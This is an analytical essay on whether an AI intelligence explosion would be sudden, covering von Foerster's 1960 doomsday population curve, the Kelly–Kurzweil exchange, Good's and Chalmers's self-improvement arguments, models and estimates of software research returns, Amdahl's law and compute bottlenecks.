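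Von Foerster named the day of the week for show. The fitted date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, and 13 November was his birthday, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes. Even that margin may be too narrow. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* includes an interactive version of the curve and reports that a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well, judged by eye. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not believe that people would multiply to infinity, and used the equation to draw attention to population control.

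Demographers hated the forecast. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes one of them, Harold Dorn, who wrote two years later that it would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable. But SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), adapted from an article by the historian Alan MacEachern, reports that the formula did better than most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists among his own publications a 1987 note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

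MacEachern says the population began falling behind the curve in about 1993, but the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, says it was still ahead in 1994. The disagreement is small, because the formula gives 5.6 billion people for the end of 1993 and current UN estimates for that date are also about 5.6 billion. Which of them is right depends on whose count one uses.

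After that the real population quickly fell far below the curve, so the forecast was clearly wrong well before November 2026. For the middle of 2020 the formula gives 28.6 billion people, when there were a little under 8 billion. For the middle of 2024 it gives about 76 billion, against the UN's 8.2 billion. The Week repeats an objection from a recent account in *Science* that a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. The formula exceeds even that generous limit in about May 2025, when it gives some 120 billion people.

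### Why growth left the curve

The 1960 study was wrong about the cause of the population boom, according to the demographer Dean Spears, as reported in Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026). Population was growing faster mainly because fewer people, especially children, were dying. Better health care and nutrition can lower death rates for a long time, but not at the same pace forever, because once most children survive, few child deaths remain to prevent. Meanwhile, people chose to have fewer children. IBTimes UK attributes this partly to easier access to contraception, education and jobs for women, and the move to cities. The birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960.

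Population growth peaked soon after the paper appeared, at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to figures in IBTimes UK. The formula called for only about 1.6% that year, so the real population was pulling ahead of the curve just as the trend of rising growth was ending. The curve took three decades to catch up. Someone checking the forecast against population counts would have found it fairly accurate into the 1980s, but could have seen the problem much earlier by watching the growth rate.

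This is a good reason to be careful with any trend that points to infinity. No population can be infinite, so a formula that reaches infinity in 2026 has to stop being true before then, and it can't be used to predict what happens afterward. Growth might level off, as it did here, or collapse, or settle into a new pattern that is faster but still finite. In von Foerster's loop, more people led to better cooperation, which led to better lives, which led to more people. Cooperation and living standards kept improving after 1963, but the last link failed because richer parents had smaller families. Good's proposed loop for machine intelligence has different links, so its chances have to be judged separately.

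### Changes of growth regime

The economist Robin Hanson describes economic history as a sequence of growth modes (foraging, farming and industry) rather than a single accelerating curve. Growth is roughly exponential within each mode, but the economy doubles far faster in each one than in the one before. On this view, farming and industry count as breaks because the growth rate moved to a new level and stayed there.

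A series of ever steeper exponentials looks much like a hyperbola, and our estimates of ancient populations are too rough to tell them apart easily. But they lead to very different forecasts. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, so growth must depart from it before then. If growth instead continues as a series of exponentials, another will follow, perhaps with a doubling time of months or weeks, but the size of the economy will remain finite. Farming and industry are only two transitions, which is very little evidence for predicting the timing or size of another.

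A singularity of this kind would be an enormous event, but it would have precedents. Someone used to an economy that doubles every few decades would be bewildered by one that doubled every month, even if the equations contained no infinity. But the precedents don't show that a change of regime has to raise the growth rate. By the numbers above, the human population also changed regime in 1963, when its growth rate began to fall.

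### Kelly and Kurzweil in 2006

Kelly's essay on The Technium attacked the idea that the curve of progress contains a special point. If you plot exponential growth on ordinary axes, the right-hand end looks nearly vertical. If you plot another ten years, that part flattens out and the new end looks nearly vertical instead. Kelly credits the clearest pictures of this to Philip Winston's post "The Singularity is Always Steep". Kelly concluded that the singularity is "always near", was near for Benjamin Franklin in 1800, and will still be near in a thousand years.

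He is right about exponentials. Since e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks)·e^(kt), moving along the curve by s years only multiplies every value by a constant. Rescaling the vertical axis by the same constant makes the picture identical, so no year on the curve can be the year of the break.

His second exhibit was "Countdown to Singularity", a chart from Kurzweil's book that plots major events in biological and technological evolution. The horizontal axis shows the time before the present, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. Both are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The events fall close to a straight line. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years short, so the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the present. The extended chart put the singularity at the moment Drum drew it. Kelly argued that Franklin's version would have put it in 1800.

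In May, Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that the extension was "utterly invalid". He wrote that a straight line can be extended if the time axis is linear and only the other axis is logarithmic, but even then one has to check that the technology won't saturate. Extending the line is a mistake when the time axis is itself logarithmic. The chart was only meant to show that the pace had quickened in the past.

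Neither of them gets this quite right. Kelly treats the straight line as a sign of exponential growth, but an exponential is straight only when the time axis is linear. Kurzweil's time axis is logarithmic, so a straight line on his chart means something closer to hyperbolic growth. Suppose the gap before the next event is always a tenth of the time before the present. A million years ago the gap was 100,000 years. Ten years ago it was one year, and yesterday it was under two and a half hours. Events become infinitely frequent at time zero, which is the present because the chart counts time back from today. Drum's extension of the line implies that milestones as important as the invention of writing occurred every few hours yesterday. Nobody thinks they did, so the line must fail somewhere before it reaches today.

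Franklin's chart is less convincing. If the milestones were fixed facts that converged on 2006, the gap in 1800 would have been about twenty years, and a chart drawn then would have levelled off there instead of running on towards zero. Franklin would have seen the same straight line only if he had chosen his own milestones and found the eighteenth century full of them. That is quite possible, since people remember recent events in more detail. But the fault would then be in how people choose milestones, and the shape of the curve doesn't prove that they choose them this way.

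Kurzweil was right that his chart could not support a forecast, although the word "Countdown" in its title suggests one. But his general rule is too strict. Von Foerster and his colleagues also used logarithmic axes for both population and time, and they could validly extend their line because they estimated the zero date from the data instead of assuming it was today. Their points fall on a straight line only if that date is right. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence he could have had, would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. To Charlemagne it would have seemed about twelve centuries away. So "always near" is true of exponential growth but not of hyperbolic growth, where the data can point to a particular date, even if something always intervenes before it.

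### From infinity to the event horizon

Kurzweil also denied that he had ever meant an infinity. His metaphor was the event horizon, where density is still finite but outsiders have great difficulty seeing in. He deliberately wrote "difficult" rather than "impossible" because physicists such as Stephen Hawking had come to think that some information might escape a black hole. He thought people can likewise reason about life after the singularity without being able to see it.

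He was entitled to this reading, which agrees with his 2005 book, but it means the steepness of his curves can't support the claim by itself. If the break is a limit of prediction, he needs to explain why prediction should fail at one time more than another, and a smooth exponential doesn't explain that.

His better answer was about thresholds. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 machines to 20,000 and then to 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network doubled from 10 million to 20 million and then to 40 million. The two periods look the same on a logarithmic plot, but the later one changed ordinary life. The curve has no special point, but its effect on the world has a threshold because the number of people who might use a network stays roughly fixed while the network grows.

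This answers much of Kelly's objection. Kurzweil dates the arrival of human-level machines by comparing growing computing power with that of the human brain, which is fixed. In the reply he estimates that imitating all the regions of a brain would take between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second. A rising curve crosses a fixed level only once, so that crossing was not "near" in 1800. Because the growth is exponential and fast, errors in the estimate also change the date only slightly. The two ends of Kurzweil's range differ by a factor of a hundred, which is fewer than seven doublings, so at one doubling a year, choosing one over the other moves the date by less than seven years. He adds that this covers only the hardware and that the software needs a separate argument.

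Crossing a threshold can pass without much notice, change the growth regime, or put an end to prediction. Kurzweil seems to want a change of regime when he writes that the process that creates intelligence will go into "hyper drive" once people understand their own brains. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his reply, where he says growth is smooth throughout and agrees that "the singularity is not a discrete event". By the end of the exchange he has given up the infinity and the sudden jump, but he keeps a smooth curve with explosive effects and a future that is hard but not impossible to foresee. Much of that is compatible with Kelly's view, but it is very different from the sudden break people expect when they hear the word "singularity".

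### Breaks that people see only afterwards

Kelly did think a change was under way, but in the same essay on The Technium he argued that real transitions are invisible to those inside them. Language and writing transformed human life, but people acquired them in steps too small to notice. He imagined a caveman at a campfire trying, without success, to make his friends see that they are all talking. The investor and writer Esther Dyson suggested to him that waking up is similar, because a dreamer doesn't know that waking is possible. Kelly therefore expected the next hundred years to feel ordinary even as life changes fundamentally.

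The population story gives Kelly some support. According to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom Último Segundo cites, von Foerster's analysis was correct at about the moment it stopped being valid, and nobody in the early 1960s could tell that growth had peaked. But this was a delay of years in recognizing a change in a statistic. Kelly's strongest examples were probably slow enough that no one alive could remember how things had been before. People notice changes within a lifetime, such as the replacement of horses by cars. Kelly's argument therefore applies best to a gradual transition. If the change took a few weeks, people would surely know that something had happened, even if they didn't understand it.

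There is also a tension in the essay, which calls the singularity a meaningless phantom and then says that a real shift to another level is coming. A reader of Kelly's newsletter later argued that in a phase transition, such as water turning to ice, new rules of organisation appear while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, so showing that the rate of change isn't special at any point on a curve doesn't rule one out. Kelly agreed, admitting that he had confused the phase transition with the intelligence explosion, one supposed way of reaching it, and said that a phase transition could come "any day now". He was right to concede this, though it removes much of the comfort readers may have taken from the original essay.

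Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration but not discontinuity, and Eden considers his theory a powerful counterargument to the singularity. But Chaisson claims only that superintelligence would be no more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier steps in the growth of complexity. Even if he is right, there could still be a break in any of the four senses, since the earlier steps may have been breaks too. Farming, for example, changed the growth regime for the populations that adopted it, even though it made no difference on a cosmic scale.

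## The argument that self-improving AI would make progress almost instantaneous

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't establish how fast it would happen. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that an "explosion" would "clearly occur" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and in 1965 he replaced "clearly" with "unquestionably". But his reasoning would be just as good if each machine took ten thousand years to design the next. To get from his argument to a sudden break, one has to add a premise about how long the steps take.

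The philosopher David Chalmers took the argument apart in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, which he puts at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. His version runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
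2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Every step in Chalmers's argument is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of interest in building the next machine, or active efforts to prevent it. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, and noted that some people would say days, but he chose decades to be cautious. His premises would therefore hold even if the two later steps took thirty years each.

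For premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Some people who doubt the explosion accept this premise. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, for example, expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years but thought an explosion improbable in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016).

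### Whether people can start the loop

Chalmers supports premise 2 with the idea of an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers expects ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, since almost every program has had room for improvement.

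Walsh objects that this confuses skill at a task with the ability to improve that skill. Learning to recognise speech doesn't teach a program to write better learning algorithms. He says those algorithms have improved slowly, and people have had to make the improvements. People, too, can learn a new task fairly easily but struggle to get better at learning in general. Average intelligence, measured without the usual rescaling of IQ scores, rose only slowly over the last century.

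The speech program is a poor test of the argument, though, because it only produces transcripts, and getting better at that could not improve a learning algorithm. For a system whose task is programming or AI research, improving the algorithm is part of the task, and Good's argument was about machines that could do such work. The comparison with people is also weak, because nobody can copy their own brain, edit the copy and test which version works better. Walsh is right on a narrower point, which is that the general history of software gives little support to Chalmers's claim that people would "likely" soon improve the algorithm behind a human-level AI.

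Kelly makes a related objection in his essay on The Technium. He calls a mind Type 1 if it can imagine another kind of intelligence but can't build its own equal. A Type 2 mind can build its equal but nothing substantially smarter. A Type 3 mind can build one smart enough to build something smarter again. People assume they are Type 3, but Kelly points out that a chimp is hundreds of times smarter than an ant and still can't make a mind smarter than a chimp. His types leave out a case that Walsh raises, in which people build a superhuman machine that can't set off an explosion. Premise 2 would then be true and premise 3 false.

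Chalmers thinks that people's ability to program is some reason to believe they are past the chimp's position. His appeal to evolution also counts against Kelly's objection. Natural selection made minds without having any intelligence, and people who set up a process of selection or learning don't have to be smart enough to understand what it produces. Kelly allows for this when he says that greater intelligence may have to evolve slowly instead of bootstrapping itself in an instant. His objection is therefore stronger against the word "soon" in premise 2 than against the rest of the premise.

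Walsh also complains that the argument treats human intelligence as a special threshold, when it is only one region of a scale that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. Chalmers doesn't need human intelligence to be special in nature. It matters to him because humans will build the first self-improving machines, and he allows that the loop could start with a less intelligent system, as long as it can improve itself. But Walsh is partly right, because saying that people are intelligent enough to start an intelligence explosion assumes much of what the argument is supposed to prove.

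### The proportionality thesis

To support premise 3, Chalmers imagines a series of machines in which each builds the next. He considers the most crucial step to be a "proportionality thesis", that gains in intelligence always lead to proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its makers and is the best they could build. The thesis implies that the best machine it can build is at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on up the series. After 49 steps, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first one.

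The thesis could fail even if progress never stopped. If the first improvement is 10% and each one after it is half the size of the last, the improvements continue forever but never total more than about 21%. Walsh makes the same point with a system that improves itself forever but never exceeds twice its original intelligence. He thinks most AI research has followed this pattern, with easy gains at the start and great difficulty later.

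Chalmers replies that a 10% gain in the abilities behind research would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, so the next gain could be well above 10%. He says relatively small differences between people seem to make large differences to what they design. His example is Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important. The example is weak because it picks the best designer out of a very large number of people, and Turing had other people's work to build on. It does show that talent matters a great deal in design, but whether the gains shrink also depends on how much harder the next design will be, which the example doesn't show.

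An upper limit on intelligence would stop the series too. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that limit. Walsh agrees there is no reason to think it has, but sees just as little reason to think the limit is far above us. He adds that no amount of computing is enough for some problems. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items in the same time. This would limit what a superintelligence could do, but it limits people too, and a machine could far surpass them without solving such problems.

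All these percentages assume a scale of intelligence, which Walsh and Chalmers both recognize as a problem. Exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on the logarithm of that scale. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. He therefore replaces intelligence with a more specific ability, such as programming, that helps a system create others with more of that ability. That ability would then explode by itself. Anything else people care about would explode only if it increased with programming ability, either directly or because better designers could build systems that had it. Chalmers finds this more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness, so his argument gives weaker support to hopes of a heaven-like outcome.

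### How long the steps take

Even if the proportionality thesis is exactly true, it determines only the size of each step, not how long the step takes. The 49 steps to a hundredfold gain take less than a year at one new machine a week, but almost five centuries at one a decade. If the first machine takes a year, and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before because there is more to get right, the 49 steps take over a thousand years.

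Chalmers recognizes the gap and fills it with the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains. But a fixed speed advantage only divides the total time by a constant. If the machines think a hundred times as fast as people and nothing else slows them down, the thousand years shrink to about ten, which is very fast by historical standards but not instantaneous.

The steps can shrink towards nothing only if speed keeps rising. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made an argument of this kind in 1985, and Chalmers calls the result a speed explosion. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version, computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time. Once the designers are machines running on the hardware they design, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next one year, the next six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers notes that physics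 rules out infinite speed, and that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Yudkowsky's version also ignores every part of chip-making except the thinking.

Walsh objects that speed isn't intelligence, and adapts Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog, which still can't play chess. That is a good answer to anyone who equates the two, but Chalmers doesn't. The example is also persuasive mostly because it is about a dog, whereas a competent engineer who thought a hundred times as fast would do a century's thinking every year.

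### A model of the feedback loop

A little algebra adds time to the argument. Let A be the capability of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research that improves it. As A rises, the research workforce gets larger or better, so the pace of research rises in proportion to A^p. But researchers take the easy improvements first, so each percentage gain gets harder to find, in proportion to A^b. The growth rate of A is then c·A^g, where g = p − b and c sets the starting speed.

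Doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^g, so each doubling takes 2^(−g) times as long as the one before. If g is above zero, the doubling times add up to a finite total, as in hyperbolic growth, and A reaches infinity in the formula after T/(1 − 2^(−g)), where T is the length of the first doubling. The results below assume a first doubling of twelve months.

| g | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until the formula reaches infinity |
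|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half as long | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 71% as long | 41 months |
| 0.1 | 93% as long | 15 years |
| 0.05 | 97% as long | 29 years |
| 0 | The same length | Never |
| −0.1 | 107% as long | Never |

Yudkowsky's speed explosion is the case g = 1, with a first doubling of two years instead of one.

The row for g = 0.1 describes a true mathematical singularity, but it would not seem sudden to anyone living through it. After five years the software would be about 59 times as capable as at the start, compared with 32 times under plain exponential growth, and people might well disagree about which curve they were on. After ten doublings the software would be a thousand times as capable, but the next doubling would still take six months and the singularity would still be seven and a half years away.

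Growth can also be sudden without a singularity. If g is exactly zero, growth is exponential, but software that doubles every eleven days still improves more than eight-billion-fold in a year. So the suddenness depends on both g and the length of the first doubling, and Good's argument doesn't include an estimate of either.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", objects that ideas get harder to find. Walsh cites a similar claim made in 2011 by Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves. They described a "complexity brake", meaning that researchers need more specialised knowledge the deeper they go into a natural system. In the model, this is the claim that b is above zero. It's hard to dispute, and it makes any explosion slower, but it doesn't rule one out, because a growing workforce of machines could outpace the growing difficulty. The loop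 dies down only if b is larger than p, and only evidence about actual research can settle whether it is.

### What Forethought's researchers estimated

In 2025 researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published several attempts to quantify the loop. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) ask how many times software doubles when the cumulative research effort put into it doubles. They call this number r. In the model above, r is p divided by b, so progress speeds up if r is greater than 1, or equivalently if g is greater than zero.

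They put the chance of acceleration at roughly 50% for the software loop without better hardware, and at 90% if AI also designed the chips and robots built them, leaving out human decisions to slow things down in both cases. They expect any acceleration to be one stretch of an S-shaped curve, since returns fall as a technology nears its physical limits. They cite a range of 0.5 to 2 for r today, from a companion paper by Eth and Davidson.

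In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from a measurement in computer vision, adjust it five times, and reach a median r of 1.2.

| Step | r after it |
|---|---|
| Measured gains in the efficiency of training vision systems | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Researchers improve models after the main training as well | 4 |
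| The supply of computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Researchers will have used up more of the easy gains by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first row is a measurement of r, and the largest adjustment is the doubling in the second row. Without that doubling, the final estimate of r would be 0.6, too low for an explosion. As a check, Davidson and Houlden count only improvements in running efficiency and get an r of 1 to 2, but this leaves out the three adjustments at the bottom of the table, which would lower the result.

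They then allow r to range from a third of the median to three times the median (0.4 to 3.6), with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. That figure follows directly from the range they chose, so it summarises their judgement and isn't a separate finding.

Their simulation starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with thirty equally capable AIs, each thinking thirty times as fast. This multiplies the thinking that goes into research by 900. They estimate that software progress would be only about eight times faster, with a range of 2 to 32, because extra researchers get in one another's way and all of them need computing power for experiments. They also estimate that software would take six to sixteen years to reach its ultimate limits at recent rates of progress, though they say this involved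 a fair amount of guesswork.

The main results are probabilities of squeezing several years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into a short time:

- The chance of three or more years' progress within one year is about 60%, and within four months about 40%.
- The chance of ten or more years' progress within one year is about 20%, and within four months about 10%.

They don't expect thirty years of progress in one year without a major change in how AI works. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, an early language model, from the first version of ChatGPT. An explosion on this scale would be a tremendous upheaval, but it would be slower than one lasting days or weeks, which by their account the philosopher Nick Bostrom found plausible in 2014.

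In the median case, nearly all of the speed comes from the initial eightfold speed-up, and the feedback mostly keeps the pace from dropping off. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has lately doubled every three months, counting as a doubling any improvement as useful as twice as many AIs working in parallel. The eightfold speed-up cuts this to about eleven days. Their median p is 0.3, which with an r of 1.2 makes g only 0.05. Because r also falls as software nears its limits, the doubling time shrinks only to about ten days, starts to lengthen after eight or nine doublings, and passes a month before the year is over. The year still contains about 26 doublings, compared with four at the recent pace.

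Whether r is above 1 therefore matters less in the first year than one might expect. With an r of 0.8, and ignoring the limits, the same formulas give about 19 doublings, although each takes longer than the last. Neither Good nor his critics put much emphasis on the fact that a loop that is slowing down can still begin very fast.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in its specific numbers. It assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe, or even to understand them. On the other hand, it holds computing power constant, when a company would probably be buying more. It also extends smooth trends, so it leaves out the possibility that a radically new kind of AI appears or that a method stops working.

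The data are poor as well. The computer-vision measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Davidson and Houlden report that its estimates of r for other software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for problem solvers, with linear programming at 1.1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes frequent measurements of software research over time as uncommon.

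Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain how easily an estimate can go wrong. One common method uses the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort, but counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields. The "residual connections" in today's language models, for example, owe a lot to work on computer vision. To measure the results of research, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume that the rate had been constant. Their own estimates for vision, game-playing and language models have central values above 1, but the range of uncertainty extends below 1.

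Ho and Whitfill also doubt the equations. Economists developed this kind of model for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years. The model also treats a smarter AI as equivalent to some number of extra copies, but they point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably change very little. They don't know whether correcting for this would raise or lower r, because greater intelligence might be worth far more than extra copies but might also be much harder to achieve.

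Their largest correction is for computing power. When they treat it as an input that extra researchers can only partly replace, their estimates of r fall by a factor of three, which puts them all below 1. Davidson and Houlden corrected for the same problem but lowered their estimate of r by only a quarter. With the larger reduction, their median r would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2, and every doubling would take longer than the one before.

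## Delays that faster thinking does not remove, and what has been measured

Research needs more than thought and computing power. Biologists wait for cells to divide, doctors wait to see whether patients recover, and physicists wait for builders to finish a particle collider. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In The Technium's *Thinkism*, he imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says "not much" happens the next day. He contrasts this with a scenario from believers in the singularity, in which the AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours and learns to design proteins in a few more. It then emails orders to laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers the parts of a self-assembling nanomachine.

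Kelly objects that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the decisive data don't exist yet. Collecting them takes experiments, and a smarter experimenter can't make a cell's metabolism run faster. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. That is too strong, since a better theorist can find new things in old data. But Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed science up, perhaps a great deal, so he is mainly objecting to the idea that progress would be instant.

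Later work on the protein step partly supports the believers. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program can quickly predict the shapes of most proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had determined by experiment, so Kelly can also cite it as an example.

### Amdahl's law

Even in the believers' scenario, the courier's delivery takes longer than the thinking. The part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go, as the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 about computers that share a job among many processors. If a share s of a job can't go any faster and the rest goes k times as fast, a job that used to take one unit of time now takes s + (1 − s)/k. The speed-up is therefore 1/(s + (1 − s)/k), which approaches 1/s as k grows without limit.

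If a ten-year project includes six months of experiments that nobody can speed up, the fixed share s is 5%. With infinitely fast thinkers, the project would still take six months, which is 20 times faster.

| Share that can't go faster | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
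| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The faster thinking already is, the less a further increase in its speed helps. In the 5% case, once thinking is a hundred times as fast, experiments take up 84% of the remaining time. Making thinking another ten times as fast raises the total speed-up only from 16.8 to 19.6 times.

A fixed delay in a feedback loop also rules out a mathematical singularity, because doubling times can't shrink towards zero if every doubling includes at least a week of waiting. Growth can still be very fast. Amdahl's law is a good argument against an overnight transition, but it gives little reason to doubt one within a decade, since even a 20-fold speed-up would fit a century of research into five years.

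To say more than that, Kelly would need a value for s, and he doesn't estimate one. It must vary enormously between fields. It is probably large in research on human ageing, where a trial may have to follow people for decades, but may be very small in AI research, where most experiments are computations. The thinkism objection is therefore much stronger against quick immortality than against machines that quickly improve machines.

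### Ways to shorten the wait

A smarter researcher can choose more informative experiments and so need fewer of them. This could reduce s, the share of the work that faster thinking cannot speed up, which Amdahl's law does not require to stay constant. If s falls from 5% to 1%, the maximum speedup rises from 20-fold to 100-fold.

Simulation can replace some experiments. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that a simulation runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that somebody still has to check it against the subject at the subject's own pace. He is probably right that a complete simulation would run slower than reality, but people rarely need one. Astronomers calculate centuries of planetary motion in seconds because they can ignore almost everything about a planet except its mass, position and velocity. Nobody yet knows how much of a living cell modelers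 can safely leave out, and finding out takes experiments.

Researchers can also run many experiments at once, but this helps only if the experiments don't depend on one another. A study of how long mice live takes about three years whether it uses fifty mice or fifty thousand. The economist Philip Trammell examines this limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Doubling all of a factory's inputs can double its output, but a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing. Standard growth models assume that technology can advance at any speed given enough researchers. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

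AI research has the same problem in two forms. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs but don't make each run shorter. A million artificial researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work and combine their results. Trammell expects AIs to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their records directly. But they would also have the same blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

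Better tools raise the limit, so the outcome depends on how fast they improve. If the ability to divide up research grows as fast as the supply of artificial researchers, an explosion happens as the standard models predict. If it grows somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower. If it grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which of these cases is right.

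### Chips, power and factories

Amdahl's law also applies to an AI company with a fixed supply of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through the objection with a formula that economists use for factories:

Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is the amount of thinking, a is the weight given to computing power, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. With K fixed at 1 and ρ = −1, the formula is Amdahl's law with a in place of s. For any negative ρ, unlimited thinking can raise the pace only to a^(1/ρ). The ceilings below assume a is one half.

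| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 | About 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 0 | No limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap software progress at between 2 and 100 times its present pace. The Forethought author thinks these estimates overstate the bottleneck. They come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research would change it by factors of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality, so the scarce input grows without new hardware.

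Algorithms have kept improving over the past decade, even though the world's chips can run fewer experiments close to the size of the largest models, because training runs have grown much faster than the stock of chips. This is good evidence against the sceptic's claim that only such experiments count. The author's choice of ρ, between −0.2 and 0, is less secure. It rests mainly on the author's view, after conversations with AI researchers, that ceilings below about 10 or 30 seem implausible. If ρ is in that range, limited computing power wouldn't hold up an explosion at the start, but could well do so later. The author gives a 10–40% chance that, without extra hardware, software improvements could be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training computation in under a year.

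Hardware has slower steps, such as manufacturing. If a new generation of chips takes a year to design and a year to manufacture, instant design would only double the pace. Likewise, adding six months of factory time to every doubling in Yudkowsky's speed explosion would keep speed from becoming infinite.

Better machines might build factories faster, so six months isn't a fixed limit either. But they would still need sites, electricity and permission. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least twenty American data-centre projects that local opposition ended in the first three months of 2026. But it also cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, so the supply of chips is growing quickly.

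### Jumps in past technologies

All this concerns what could slow a sudden change. How often technology has jumped in the past is a separate matter. A research project on the future of AI, AI Impacts (2015), began collecting cases, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported results for 37 trends. (The project's main page counts 38 measures.)

The researchers extended each trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential. They then measured how far a new record exceeded the trend's prediction, in years of progress at the old rate. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted (carried electricity without resistance) had risen by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised it by nearly 60 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress. The researchers called a jump "large" if it equaled more than a century of progress, and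 "robust" if Grace judged that it clearly lay outside any reasonable extension of the trend.

Ten events passed both tests, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb. The atomic bomb's jump in explosive power per unit of weight was equal to about seven thousand years of progress. Another five events were robust jumps equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress.

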